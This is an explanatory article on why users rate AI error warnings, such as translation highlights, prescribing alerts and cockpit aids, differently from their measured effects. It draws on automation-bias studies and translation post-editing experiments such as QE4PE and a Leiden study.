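# Why AI error warnings can seem more useful than they are: user ratings and measured effects

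## What error warnings are and how their value is measured

An error warning is any automatic signal that a piece of work may contain a mistake. A translation tool may highlight a doubtful phrase, a review tool may comment on a line of a program, hospital software may show an alert when a doctor prescribes a dangerous drug, and image-analysis software may mark a spot on an X-ray. A person then decides whether the mistake is real and what to do about it. People who work with such tools often speak well of them, even when the tools hardly improve the speed or quality of their work. Eight translators in Leiden corrected machine translations with the help of highlights and suggested corrections, and they valued that help more than their measured speed and quality justified. People also sometimes dismiss warnings that did help them.

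Asking whether such a tool "works" can mean three things: whether the warnings are correct, whether users find them useful, and whether the work improves. A developer can check correctness without users by comparing the warnings with a list of known errors. Researchers measure perceived usefulness by asking people who used the tool how useful it was. The measured effect is the difference in time, quality or errors between work done with the tool and comparable work done without it. Measuring it requires a comparison because users never see how the same task would have gone without the warnings.

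### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how correct a tool's warnings are. Precision is the share of warnings that point to a real error, and recall is the share of real errors that receive a warning. Developers can usually raise one by accepting a lower value of the other. For example, if they set the tool to warn only when an error is very likely, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors.

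Measuring precision and recall requires a list of the real errors, and in some kinds of work people disagree about what belongs on it. For machine translation, translators' edits can substitute for that list. *QE4PE* (2025), an experiment on post-editing (correcting a machine translation by hand), treats precision as the share of highlighted text that translators edited, and recall as the share of edited text that was highlighted. But highlights change what people edit. Translators working from English into Italian edited more than twice as much with highlights as without them, whichever method had produced the highlights, even though the different methods' highlights overlapped by only 15% to 39%. Translators working into Dutch did not react in the same way. When a person edits a phrase because it is highlighted, the tool's apparent precision goes up whether or not the phrase was wrong.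 *QE4PE* therefore also compares the highlights with the edits of translators who saw no highlights.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose that 5 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, and that a detector flags all five of their mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) along with 5% of the healthy ones. That makes about 50 false alarms, so only about 9% of the flagged mammograms show cancer, even though the detector misses nothing. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) told 28 radiologists how common the cancer was, how often a detector caught it, how often it raised a false alarm and whether it had flagged a particular mammogram. The radiologists then estimated the chance of cancer without seeing the image. Their estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high. They overestimated even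 when the detector caught every cancer and had not flagged the mammogram, which meant the chance was zero. The task differs from practice, where radiologists look at the image and decide whether to recall the patient. Still, specialists with all the relevant numbers could not work out what the detector's result was worth, which is a reason not to expect users to do so with error warnings.

### Ratings, measurements and trials

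Researchers usually collect opinions on a rating scale. Typically, people rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree that the tool helped them work more accurately. Interviews add detail. Both methods are inexpensive and record things that timing the work cannot, such as whether the warnings were irritating or the work felt less tiring.

Measuring the work itself is harder. Time is the simplest part, provided researchers time the whole task, including the minutes users spend reading and rejecting false warnings. Judges have to score quality, and if they know which writers had the tool, their expectations may affect their marks. In blind quality scoring, researchers withhold that information. Missed errors are hard to count because in ordinary work nobody knows how many errors there were to find. Researchers therefore use planted errors, which they insert on purpose so that they can count how many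 people find them. Planted errors are somewhat less realistic, since they may be more frequent than natural ones or easier to spot.

These measurements show little about the tool's effect without a fair comparison. If translators could choose whether to switch the highlights on, the most motivated or skilled might be more likely to do so, and their better work would look like an effect of the tool. A randomised trial decides by chance which people use the tool, or which tasks it is used for, so that the groups are comparable. In some trials, each person does part of the work with the tool and part without it, which also keeps differences in skill between people from affecting the comparison.

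*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several ways in which a randomized trial can still go wrong. For instance, people in the comparison group may use AI on their own, or a developer may update the model during the trial. The outcome may also be a poor measure of what matters. Completion time and accuracy are easy to record but may reflect little of the quality of someone's reasoning, and a sound trial of a badly chosen outcome gives "a credible answer to the wrong question". The guidelines also advise readers to treat a single trial as evidence about one configuration of users, task and software. A result about error warnings from novices using one tool may therefore not apply to experts using another.

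### What a non-significant result means

Many trials of error warnings report that a difference in time or quality was "not statistically significant". This does not prove that the tool made no difference. The usual test calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the tool had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when this probability is below 5%. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a calculation that assumes there is no effect cannot also be evidence that there is none. A high p-value may mean that the tool has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. The second possibility is always a serious one when a study has only a handful of participants.

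To argue that an effect is absent, or at least too small to matter, a researcher can decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, excludes anything that large. Halsey illustrates this with invented heart rates of red deer, where a difference of less than 10 beats a minute between walking and rutting would be too small to matter. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.245, which is far from significant. If the interval lies entirely between −10 and 10 beats, the researcher can rule out a meaningful difference. If it extends beyond −10, the data are inconclusive and the researcher should collect more. Similarly, if a trial of error warnings finds "no significant change in speed", a hospital or translation agency can learn very little from that result until it knows how large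 a time saving or loss is still compatible with the data.

Published papers often misinterpret non-significant results. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten psychology journals, all of which mentioned a non-significant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the result as a sign that there is no effect, and only 4% to 8% openly raise the possibility that an effect exists and the study failed to find it. They counted strictly, including softer wording such as a remark that two groups were similar.

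### A worked example

A tool with respectable scores can add little. In an invented example, a text has 100 sentences, 10 of which contain an error, and a reader without help finds 7 of those 10. A tool flags 8 of the sentences with errors and 12 correct ones. Its precision is 40%, because 8 of its 20 warnings are right, and its recall is 80%, because it catches 8 of the 10 errors.

Suppose the reader now goes through the text with the warnings switched on, checks every flagged sentence, fixes the real errors and leaves the correct sentences alone. The tool has pointed out eight real errors, which looks like a good result to the reader, but the reader finds 70% of errors unaided. If the errors the tool catches are no easier or harder for the reader than the rest, the reader would have found about 5.6 of those 8 anyway, so the tool adds 2.4. With the warnings, the reader finds 9.4 errors on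 average, the 8 flagged ones and 1.4 of the 2 that the tool missed, compared with 7 without help.

Assuming independence is generous, because software and people may well find the same errors easy to spot. If the 8 errors the tool finds include all 7 that the reader would have found, the gain is one error. At best, the reader already finds both of the errors that the tool misses, and the gain is 3. The tool's precision and recall are the same in every case, so a buyer cannot use them to work out which case applies.

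The calculation also assumes that the reader checks unflagged sentences as carefully as before. If the reader becomes half as careful and finds only 35% of the unflagged errors, the number found among the two that the tool missed falls from 1.4 to 0.7 on average, and the gain from the tool falls from 2.4 extra errors found to 1.7. Checking 20 flagged sentences at 15 seconds each adds five minutes, or about three minutes for every extra error found, unless the reader saves time by skimming the rest. If the reader also trusts the tool enough to change two of the twelve correct sentences it flagged, and introduces an error into each, the text ends up with slightly more errors than it would have had without the tool.

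### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to miss problems that an automatic aid fails to flag (omission errors) and to follow the aid when it is wrong (commission errors). In a commission error, the person either doesn't check the false signal or follows it despite evidence against it. In *Automation bias*, a study of pilots in highly computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues trace the bias to the use of automatic cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People use the signal as a short cut and stop looking for themselves.

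People also miss things without automatic aids, so an omission error counts against the aid only if the same person would have done better alone. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in a flight-simulation experiment published in 1999. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events. Half of the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid then stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

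Of the six events the aid did not announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (about 41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (about 3%). The percentages appear in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an account of the published article. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (about 65%), though a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake. They did not think the aid was infallible, since on average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

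The aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it, because it was right about the large majority of events and helped with those. It prevented many ordinary lapses but introduced some new ones. In the questionnaire, students with the aid who agreed more strongly that it had made them more accurate tended to make more errors of both kinds. The sample of 39 people is small, and the correlation does not show whether the belief led to the errors, but in this group a favourable opinion of the aid was not a sign of using it well.

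Students at a simulator may not behave like professionals, but pilots and radiologists have also followed wrong messages or suggestions in experiments. In other trials that Aviation Today describes, pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false message about an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, although five other fire indicators were available. Afterwards, the pilots said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In medicine, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The drop was smaller among very experienced readers but still large, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The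 researchers had first shown every reader ten cases with correct suggestions to build trust, so the drop may not be the same size in a clinic.

These aids recommended an action or a rating. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested error warnings in the strict sense. They asked 120 medical students near the end of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients, and planted one dangerous drug in each patient's list. The students missed the planted error in 49.1% of cases with no alerts and in 8.3% with correct alerts. When the software flagged a safe drug instead of the planted error, they missed the error in 77.8% of cases and wrongly withheld the safe drug in 64.3%, although the researchers had told them to double-check alerts against a drug reference. The share of errors the students caught on their own fell from about 51% to 22%,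 a steeper drop than the halving in the worked example. Part of the drop may come from the study's design, since students who had just dealt with a false alert might have felt they had finished checking.

Even so, such alerts could be well worth having. If the students' error rates stayed the same, and ignoring false alerts, software that flagged more than about 41% of the dangerous prescriptions would prevent more misses than it caused. The threshold is that low because the students missed half of the planted errors when they worked alone. The same warnings would help the reader in the worked example much less, because that reader finds seven in ten errors unaided.

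## Eight translators given highlights and suggested corrections

Professional translators who correct machine translations have more practice at finding mistakes than the medical students in the prescribing experiment, but they still miss some, and mistakes become harder to see as machine translation gets more fluent. *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could help eight professional English-to-Dutch translators by marking doubtful passages and suggesting better wording. Most of them believed that the suggested wording made them faster and improved their translations, but the researchers found no difference in speed or overall quality. With highlights but no suggestions, the translators fixed far more of the serious errors, yet most of them said the highlights made no difference.

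### How the experiment worked

Each translator corrected eight texts of about 200 words, four of them news and four biomedical. They did one text of each type in each of four conditions:

- no aid
- highlights from xCOMET, a quality-estimation program
- highlights from xTower, an automatic post-editor
- the same xTower highlights with suggested corrections

The researchers rotated the texts so that two translators corrected each text in each condition. This largely evens out differences in difficulty between the texts.

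The editor showed minor errors in yellow and major ones in orange. In the condition with suggestions, translators could hover over a highlight to see the proposed wording and click to insert it. The instructions were to make only the changes needed for a publishable translation and not to spend too long polishing. The translators rated the aid after each text and were interviewed at the end. They did not know which program had produced the highlights.

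The editing software recorded time and keystrokes. One expert marked the remaining errors and scored the translations by direct assessment. Scores in this method range from 0 for a completely inadequate translation to 100 for a perfect one (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, *xCOMET*, 2023). The researchers also planted 16 critical errors across the eight texts and counted how many the translators fixed.

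### How the software produces highlights and suggestions

Quality estimation software predicts where a machine translation is wrong without comparing it to a correct translation. One such program, xCOMET, takes the English source and the Dutch translation as input. It splits the translation into words and parts of words, then estimates how likely each piece is to be correct or to belong to a minor, major or critical error. It joins neighbouring pieces that are probably wrong into one highlight, which takes the severity of its worst piece. Because some pieces are only parts of words, a highlight can start or stop in the middle of a word. Guerreiro and colleagues trained xCOMET first on about a million translations that people had scored, then on about 176,000 examples with marked errors, some of them artificial. xCOMET does not explain its highlights or suggest replacements.

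An automatic post-editor rewrites the translation instead. One such post-editor, xTower (Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2024), is a language model that takes the source, the machine translation and a list of errors marked by a person or by another program, such as xCOMET. It generates an explanation of each error and then a full corrected translation. In one example, a German translation has people wearing "avalanche signs" where the English has "avalanche beacons". xTower's explanation describes beacons as devices for locating people under snow, and its corrected translation uses the German term for them.

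Wherever a corrected translation differs from the original machine translation, the editing tool can highlight the original words and suggest the new ones. xTower's highlights are made this way, so they show only where the rewrite uses different words, which may correct a mistake or replace one good phrase with another. xCOMET instead highlights passages where it predicts an error.

Over-correction, or making needless changes, is a common problem in automatic post-editors, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), a report on a yearly competition for such software. Treviso and colleagues found that xTower helped weak translations most and that good ones may be better left unchanged. xCOMET also tends to mark too much. On one of Treviso and colleagues' test sets, it flagged 108,507 passages, while human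 annotators had marked 69,564.

### Speed and quality

Six of the eight translators thought they worked faster with suggestions, and seven thought their translations improved. Four praised the suggestions for reducing effort. The measurements do not support these impressions. The four conditions did not differ significantly in productivity, measured in characters per second (F(3,21) = 0.75, p = 0.53), editing time (p = 0.94), number of keystrokes (p = 0.80) or the expert's quality scores (p = 0.65).

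The F statistic compares the differences between conditions with the random variation that remains after accounting for some translators being faster than others. If the conditions have no effect, F is about 1 on average. A value of 0.75 means that the four conditions differed slightly less than they typically would by chance, so the data give no evidence of a gain in speed, but an estimate from eight people is too imprecise to rule one out.

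An invented example shows how imprecise an average from eight translators can be. Suppose that suggestions speed up some translators and slow down others, and that the time saved varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With eight translators, the 95% confidence interval extends about 17 points on either side of the average, so a measured saving of 5% would be compatible with anything from a 12% loss to a 22% saving. The true average saving would have to be about 23% for such a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Eight people are enough to reveal a large benefit that nearly everyone shares, so van Tellingen and colleagues would probably have seen it if suggestions had cut most translators' time by a third.

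The timer did not record time outside the sentence that the translator had open, which may have affected another result. Translators rated the biomedical texts as harder than the news texts (3.47 against 2.88 on a five-point scale), but they spent less recorded time on them, about 53 seconds per sentence against 69. Van Tellingen and colleagues suggest that technical language is demanding to read but more predictable, so the machine translation needs less correction. The expert did find fewer errors in the biomedical machine translations. However, the *QE4PE* experiment had found that biomedical texts required time-consuming checks of terminology. If translators looked up terms without a sentence open, the timer missed that work, and their difficulty ratings were more accurate than the recorded times suggest. The results would also leave out any time that suggestions saved on these look-ups.

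The quality scores are also limited because they come from one person. A rater who scores inconsistently adds random scatter, and one with firm tastes in style may favour the wording that one condition encourages. Either problem can easily hide small differences between conditions. Strictness alone cannot create or hide a difference, because a strict rater is equally strict in all four conditions.

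Such tastes matter more for minor errors than for major ones. In the news texts, the expert counted an average of 0.62 major errors per sentence before correction and 0.10 afterwards, while minor errors barely changed, from 1.14 to 1.13. The translators had removed most of the major errors and apparently left the minor ones, perhaps because they were told to make only necessary changes. They may also have disagreed with the expert about what counted as an error.

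Experienced annotators often disagree about which errors a translation contains. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured how well people agree when they mark errors in the same translation. It treated one person's marks as the correct answer and scored another's against them using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. When any overlap between two marks counted as agreement, F1 was 0.51. For minor errors it was only 0.33. A second expert in Leiden might therefore have produced a rather different list of minor errors, and perhaps different scores. The Leiden study suggests that a dramatic change in quality is unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small one.

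### The planted errors

The planted errors were all critical, so such disagreement is less likely for them. The translators fixed 62.5% of them without aid, 90.6% with highlights from either xCOMET or xTower, and 84.4% with suggestions. The counts printed beside these percentages do not match them, but the percentages correspond to 20, 29, 29 and 27 out of 32, the number of planted errors per condition that the design implies.

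Five of the eight translators said the highlights made no difference, despite the apparently substantial benefit. Three called the highlights distracting, two said they disrupted their work and two complained of extra manual effort. Only two liked working with them, describing them as extra support or a safety net.

The size of the benefit per translator helps explain this. In each condition, a translator encountered an average of four planted errors. Translators fixed 2.5 of them without aid and 3.6 with highlights, so the highlights helped each translator catch about one more serious error in two texts. Translators could hardly notice this gain while working, but they saw every needless highlight.

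Fixing one more critical error would also not show up clearly in an average quality score. If the two texts have 20 sentences in total and a critical error lowers its sentence's score by 50 points, fixing one more raises the average by 2.5 points. The researchers could easily have missed a rise of that size, because scores for individual sentences had a standard deviation of about 18 points and only eight translators took part. The flat quality scores are therefore compatible with a real improvement in the errors that matter most, such as a wrong dose in a medical text.

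The researchers do not report a significance test for the planted errors. Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.016 for the difference between 20 and 29 errors fixed out of 32 if all 64 chances to fix an error were independent. But the same eight people appear in both conditions and the same 16 errors recur, so the evidence could be weaker than this p-value suggests. The translators did fix more errors in all three conditions with highlights than without aid, but the difference between 27 and 29 is too small to show that suggestions made people less careful.

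The software alone would have helped less. xCOMET flagged only 11 of the 16 planted errors and xTower only 10, so the researchers highlighted the rest by hand. The 90.6% figure is therefore the share of planted errors that translators fixed when all of them were highlighted. If translators fixed 90.6% of highlighted errors and 62.5% of the others, they would have fixed about 82% of the planted errors with xCOMET's own highlights and about 80% with xTower's.

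Automation bias could reduce the benefit further. If the highlights made translators half as likely to fix an unmarked error, the totals would fall to about 72% and 68%. That would still be better than working without aid, but the gain would be much smaller than in the experiment. A larger study that also used near-perfect highlights gives a better idea of the most such warnings can achieve.

### Highlights that seemed accurate

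The translators did not know which program had produced the highlights. They gave xTower's an average of 3.50 out of 5 for accuracy and xCOMET's 2.75, a significant difference (p = 0.039). They also rated xTower's as more useful, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.21). In the interviews, five translators said the highlights had seemed more accurate in the texts marked by xTower, and three noticed no clear difference.

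| | No aid | xCOMET highlights | xTower highlights | xTower highlights with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors fixed | 62.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Rated usefulness (1–5) | – | 2.69 | 3.38 | 4.12 (suggestions) |
| Rated accuracy (1–5) | – | 2.75 | 3.50 | 3.75 (suggestions) |
| Highlights edited | – | 48% | 53% | – |
| Suggestions accepted | – | – | – | 49% |

The ranking was reversed when the researchers compared the highlights with human edits. Following the method of *QE4PE*, they counted a passage as an error only if both translators who had corrected the text unaided had changed it. They then calculated average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that summarises how precise the highlights are at different levels of recall. xCOMET scored 0.175 and xTower 0.094, both well below the average of 0.51 for an individual translator's edits measured against the edits that both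 had made.

The reversal surprised the researchers, who had tried both programs on texts from the *QE4PE* experiment before designing the study. On those texts, xTower had agreed better with human edits, scoring 0.305 against 0.191 for biomedical texts and 0.313 against 0.214 for social media posts. Eight short texts, with two unaided translators for each, are limited evidence for ranking two programs, and the order might change again with other texts. But the translators' ratings in Leiden did not follow the agreement measured there.

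This may be because the two measures treat matters of taste differently. If one unaided translator rewrites a clumsy phrase and the other leaves it alone, the comparison with human edits counts the phrase as correct. xTower's highlights often fall on such phrases, because it changes wording that it could have left alone. A translator who sees the highlight may agree that the phrase could be better and judge the highlight accurate, even though few people would have changed the phrase without it. The study did not test this explanation. The translators' ratings also cover the highlights on errors that the researchers had marked by hand, which complicates the explanation slightly.

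It is unclear which measure is right, because people disagree about whether a translation contains any errors. Annotators in the study by Almaghout and colleagues rarely agreed on which passages were error-free, with an F1 of only 0.10. Many of these passages were several paragraphs long, so one annotator marking a minor problem was enough to cause a disagreement.

Developers can tell the software to ignore matters of taste. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gives a language model's instructions for finding translation errors. The model may flag a passage only if it is certain that the passage is wrong. If its reason would include words such as "awkward" or "more natural", it must treat the problem as a preference and not flag it. This rule should make highlights better match the edits that everyone considers necessary, but the ratings from Leiden suggest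 that it might not make translators like the highlights more.

### Why translators liked the suggestions

The suggestions appeared on the same xTower highlights used in the condition without suggestions, so any difference in how translators received them must come mainly from the replacement wording. Translators rated the suggestions 4.12 out of 5 for usefulness and the highlights alone 3.38. Some of that difference may come from the questions, because one was about suggestions and the other about highlights. However, the interviews are consistent with the ratings. Several translators said that suggestions made the text more fluent or helped them think of other solutions, and at least one compared them to a sparring partner.

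Van Tellingen and colleagues conclude that a suggested correction changes how translators see a wrong highlight. Suppose the software highlights "begin" in the correct phrase "begin treatment". Without a suggestion, a careful translator has to look for a mistake, perhaps by rereading the source or checking a medical dictionary, and it is hard to know when to stop because there is no mistake to find. If the software suggests "start", the translator can see at once that the choice is a matter of taste. The highlight is still a false error warning, but the translator can treat it as an optional edit and quickly reject it.

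An explanation could have a similar effect. In a sample of xTower's explanations, Treviso and colleagues found that about 55% concerned passages that a person or program had wrongly marked as errors. Roughly half of those were still valuable, for example because they pointed out that the translation was correct.

Five translators said that suggestions made them more confident in their choices, and three said the same about highlights. Highlights made some translators question what they knew when they were unsure about a news topic, probably because a warning without a reason is most unsettling to someone who cannot easily check it. But greater confidence is useful only if the suggestions are right, and seven of the eight translators said that suggestions had influenced their choices.

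The translators accepted 49% of the suggestions on average, with individuals ranging from 27% to 77%. The rejected suggestions were not necessarily wrong, since many proposed changes were matters of taste and the instructions discouraged polishing. When translators accepted more suggestions, they also tended to rate them as more useful (ρ = 0.67, p = 0.005). This correlation is fairly strong, but it is based on 16 ratings, two from each translator, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with 16 independent ratings. Good suggestions may lead people to accept more of them and rate them highly, or people who like suggestions may do both whatever the quality. Acceptance did not correlate significantly with rated accuracy.

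Translators accepted about 60% of suggestions in biomedical texts and 37% in news, though this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Ratings hardly differed between the two kinds of text. Translators rated usefulness at 4.25 for biomedical texts and 4.00 for news, and they rated accuracy slightly higher for news, where they rejected more suggestions.

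In Leiden, translators accepted half of the suggestions but showed no measurable gain in speed or quality. The acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that such a tool is valuable, though a company selling one could easily treat it as proof. Reading the suggestions, including those they rejected, may have used up the time the translators saved on typing. Some accepted suggestions may also have replaced one good phrase with another, which would give the expert no reason to rate the translation higher. The translators may still have been right to prefer the new phrases, and may have found the work more pleasant, but these measurements would not capture either benefit.

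The results may not apply to other translators or languages. English and Dutch are closely related, and there is plenty of text in both for training translation software. Where the machine translation is worse, a post-editor has more to correct, but the highlights and suggestions may also be wrong more often. Experience could matter too. Universiteit Leiden's *Smarter edits* project page describes a second study with student translators, who might miss more errors on their own and so gain more from highlights, or might follow wrong suggestions more readily.

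The professionals wanted to choose their own aids, for example with a button to switch them on and off. This would let them avoid highlights they find distracting. But judging by their opinions, many would keep the suggestions and turn off the plain highlights, even though the professionals fixed at least as many planted errors with the highlights alone.

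## Translators given perfect error highlights

Research on quality estimation mostly measures how accurately software finds errors, on the assumption that sufficiently accurate highlights will help translators. If so, van Tellingen and colleagues may have found unchanged speeds and lukewarm opinions in Leiden only because current software marks too many of the wrong passages. *QE4PE* tested this assumption by giving some professional translators near-ideal highlights based on other professionals' corrections. These highlights did not make translators consistently faster, and translators did not rate them as more useful than automatic ones. They may still have improved the work, since translators into Italian left fewer than half as many errors with them as without highlights, though translators into Dutch showed no such reduction.

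### The 80% threshold

Researchers often express the accuracy of highlights as an F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. The tool in the worked example has a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%, so its F1 score is 53%.

Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, estimated that highlights start to help at an F1 of about 80%. They asked 17 people, all but one of them professional translators, to correct 32 sentences machine-translated from English into German. Words the software classified as correct appeared in green, and the others in red. For a quarter of the sentences, the colours came from a real program with an F1 of 63.5%. For the rest, the researchers simulated programs with scores of 75%, 85% and 95% by changing some of the correct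 labels.

After each sentence, the translators rated how helpful the colours had been on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 1.5 for the real program, and 3.25, 7 and 8 for the simulated ones with F1 scores of 75%, 85% and 95%. Ratings pass the neutral midpoint between 75% and 85%, although nobody tested 80%. Translators also worked faster as the F1 rose, but the difference in speed between 85% and 95% was not significant.

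Every sentence had coloured highlights, so the experiment can show that accurate highlights are better than inaccurate ones but not that they are better than none. The difference may arise because inaccurate highlights slow people down, even if accurate ones don't help. The translations also improved as the F1 rose, but the researchers measured quality by closeness to a single reference translation. They acknowledge that this only shows that hints towards a reference bring translations closer to it. The simulated F1 scores are uncertain too. If the researchers applied their formula as printed, about 15% of words would still have had the wrong colour at the 95% level, which is too many for such a high F1.

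The experiment also compared plain red and green with shades meant to show how certain the program was. At the two higher levels, translators rated the shades more favourably. But the researchers had picked the shades at random within each colour, so the shades contained no information about certainty. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the shades gave translators a stronger feeling of control.

### Scores for whole sentences

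In other experiments, translators saw a score for each sentence, which can help them decide whether to correct a machine translation or start again. The results were mixed, even when the scores were accurate.

Turchi, Negri and Federico (2015), in *MT Quality Estimation for Computer-assisted Translation*, had four professionals correct an Italian translation of a software manual. Half of the sentences had a green or red flag, and half had a neutral grey one. The translators took an average of 8.1 seconds per word with coloured flags and 9.6 with grey ones, but times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.33). After adjusting for each person's usual speed, the researchers found that the sentence with the coloured flag was corrected faster in 51.7% of comparisons, a statistically significant but tiny advantage.

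The clearest gains were for sentences of 6 to 20 words with a machine translation of medium quality. Turchi and colleagues looked at three ranges of length and ten levels of quality, so some apparent gains could be due to chance. When they repeated the analysis using only sentences with correct flags, the overall conclusions stayed the same. Even in the best case, the coloured flags did better in only about 56% of comparisons.

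Parra Escartín, Béchara and Orăsan (2017) found in *Questing for Quality Estimation A User Study* that accurate scores made post-editing more efficient. The translators in that study nevertheless had generally negative opinions of the scores, according to Liu, Dai and Li (2025) in *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow*. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Teixeira and O'Brien found no significant effect even from accurate scores.

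Liu and colleagues' own experiment was more encouraging. They asked 31 translation students to correct Chinese translations of English news, first without grades and a week later with a grade of A, B or C beside each sentence. The students took 1.27 seconds per word without grades and 0.95 with them, a significant saving of about a quarter. However, the task without grades always came first and the students had little experience of post-editing, so some of the saving could come from practice.

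### How QE4PE worked

*QE4PE* involved 42 professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half into Dutch. In each language, three prepared the near-ideal highlights, twelve did the main task and six assessed the results. The main task used 51 short documents containing nearly 6,800 English words, about half from biomedical abstracts and half from social media posts. The researchers planted 13 critical errors in the machine translations, such as swapped numbers and wrong acronyms.

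The twelve translators in each language worked in four groups of three:

- **No highlights.** They saw only the English text and the machine translation.
- **Model uncertainty.** The highlights marked words about which the translation model itself was unsure. The researchers ran the model ten times with random parts of its network switched off and marked the words whose probability varied most.
- **xCOMET.** The highlights came from the trained quality-estimation program that van Tellingen and colleagues later used in Leiden.
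- **Near-ideal highlights.** This was the perfect-warning condition, in which people decide where the warnings go. Passages that two of the three earlier editors had changed appeared as minor errors, and passages that all three had changed appeared as major ones.

Because translators differ greatly in speed, the researchers first timed everyone on a practice task. They then put one fast, one average and one slow translator in each group. None of the translators knew which kind of highlights they had.

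The automatic highlights agreed only modestly with the earlier editors. xCOMET had an average precision of 0.16 in Italian and 0.19 in Dutch against the passages that at least two editors had changed. On the same measure, model uncertainty scored 0.23 and 0.31, and individual editors scored about 0.53 and 0.55. If inaccuracy were the main obstacle, the near-ideal highlights should have had a clear advantage.

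### Speed

No group was consistently faster than the others. Individual translators remained fast or slow whichever highlights they had. A statistical model of editing times accounted for 93% of the variation when it included the identity of the translator and the sentence, and 41% when it did not.

The effect of highlights also seemed to depend on the language. The researchers write that highlights made translators into Italian significantly faster and hardly affected those into Dutch. But in their table of results for editing time, the coefficients for Italian with highlights are positive, which would normally mean that the work took longer. It is safer to conclude only that the effect differed between the two languages.

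The effect of highlights on speed also differed by type of text. After the main task, every translator corrected a few more texts without highlights, so the researchers could compare each person's speed with and without them. Two thirds of the translators were slower with highlights on biomedical texts, some by a factor of two, while two thirds were faster with them on social media posts, some by a factor of three. Translators may stop to check a highlighted medical term, whereas an awkward phrase in a post is often quick to fix.

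This comparison is rough because the extra texts were different from those in the main task and included only two biomedical abstracts, totaling 257 words. If those abstracts happened to be easy, highlights that had no effect would seem to slow people down.

### How much translators edited

Translators into Italian changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, depending on the type of highlight. Translators into Dutch changed less of the text with highlights (9% to 11%) than without them (14%). The researchers suggest that cultural factors might influence how people respond to highlights.

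The whole Dutch decrease could simply reflect one person's habits. Only three people worked into Dutch without highlights, and the one with average speed edited unusually heavily, changing 32% of the social media text and 19% of the biomedical text. The other two changed about as much as colleagues of similar speed who had highlights. The Italian increase is more convincing because it appears among fast, average and slow translators, though it also relies on a comparison with only three people.

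### Separating found errors from prompted edits

Because highlights can prompt edits that translators would not otherwise have made, the researchers also laid the highlights over edits made by people who never saw them. The calculation for the near-ideal Italian highlights works as follows:

1. The translators who saw these highlights changed 37% of the highlighted text. This is the measured precision, 0.37.
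2. The researchers placed the same highlights over the same sentences as corrected by the translators without highlights. Those translators had changed 18% of the text that the highlights would have covered. This is the projected precision, 0.18.
3. The difference of 0.19 estimates how much showing the highlights increased editing in those places.

About half of the measured precision therefore seems to come from showing the highlights. Precision also fell by about half for automatic highlights in Italian, from 0.28 to 0.14 for xCOMET and from 0.25 to 0.11 for model uncertainty.

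The projected precision is still well above the 0.06 expected from randomly placed highlights, a figure that is low because the translators without highlights changed so little. Those translators were six times as likely to change text that the near-ideal highlights would have marked as they were to change other text (18% against 3%). The highlights were mostly in sensible places, but seeing them led people to edit more of the marked text.

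Both figures look low partly because the researchers counted individual characters. If a translator changes the highlighted Italian word "traduttore" to its feminine form "traduttrice", only the ending changes, so the precision for that word is about 0.3 even though the highlight was justified.

The method assumes that the two groups would have edited equally without highlights. This is somewhat doubtful, because the translators with near-ideal highlights changed 8% of the text outside them, compared with 3% for the other group. The highlights may have made them more suspicious of the whole translation, or these three people may edit more than the others anyway. If they do, the projection overestimates how many edits the highlights prompted.

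In Dutch, the projected precision of the near-ideal highlights (0.28) was slightly higher than the measured precision (0.26). But the Dutch projection uses the edits of the same unusually heavy editor, so it is less reliable than the Italian one. The highlights did influence how translators edited. Those who saw them concentrated their edits on the marked passages and changed little else, while those without highlights edited more everywhere.

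### Errors left in the translations

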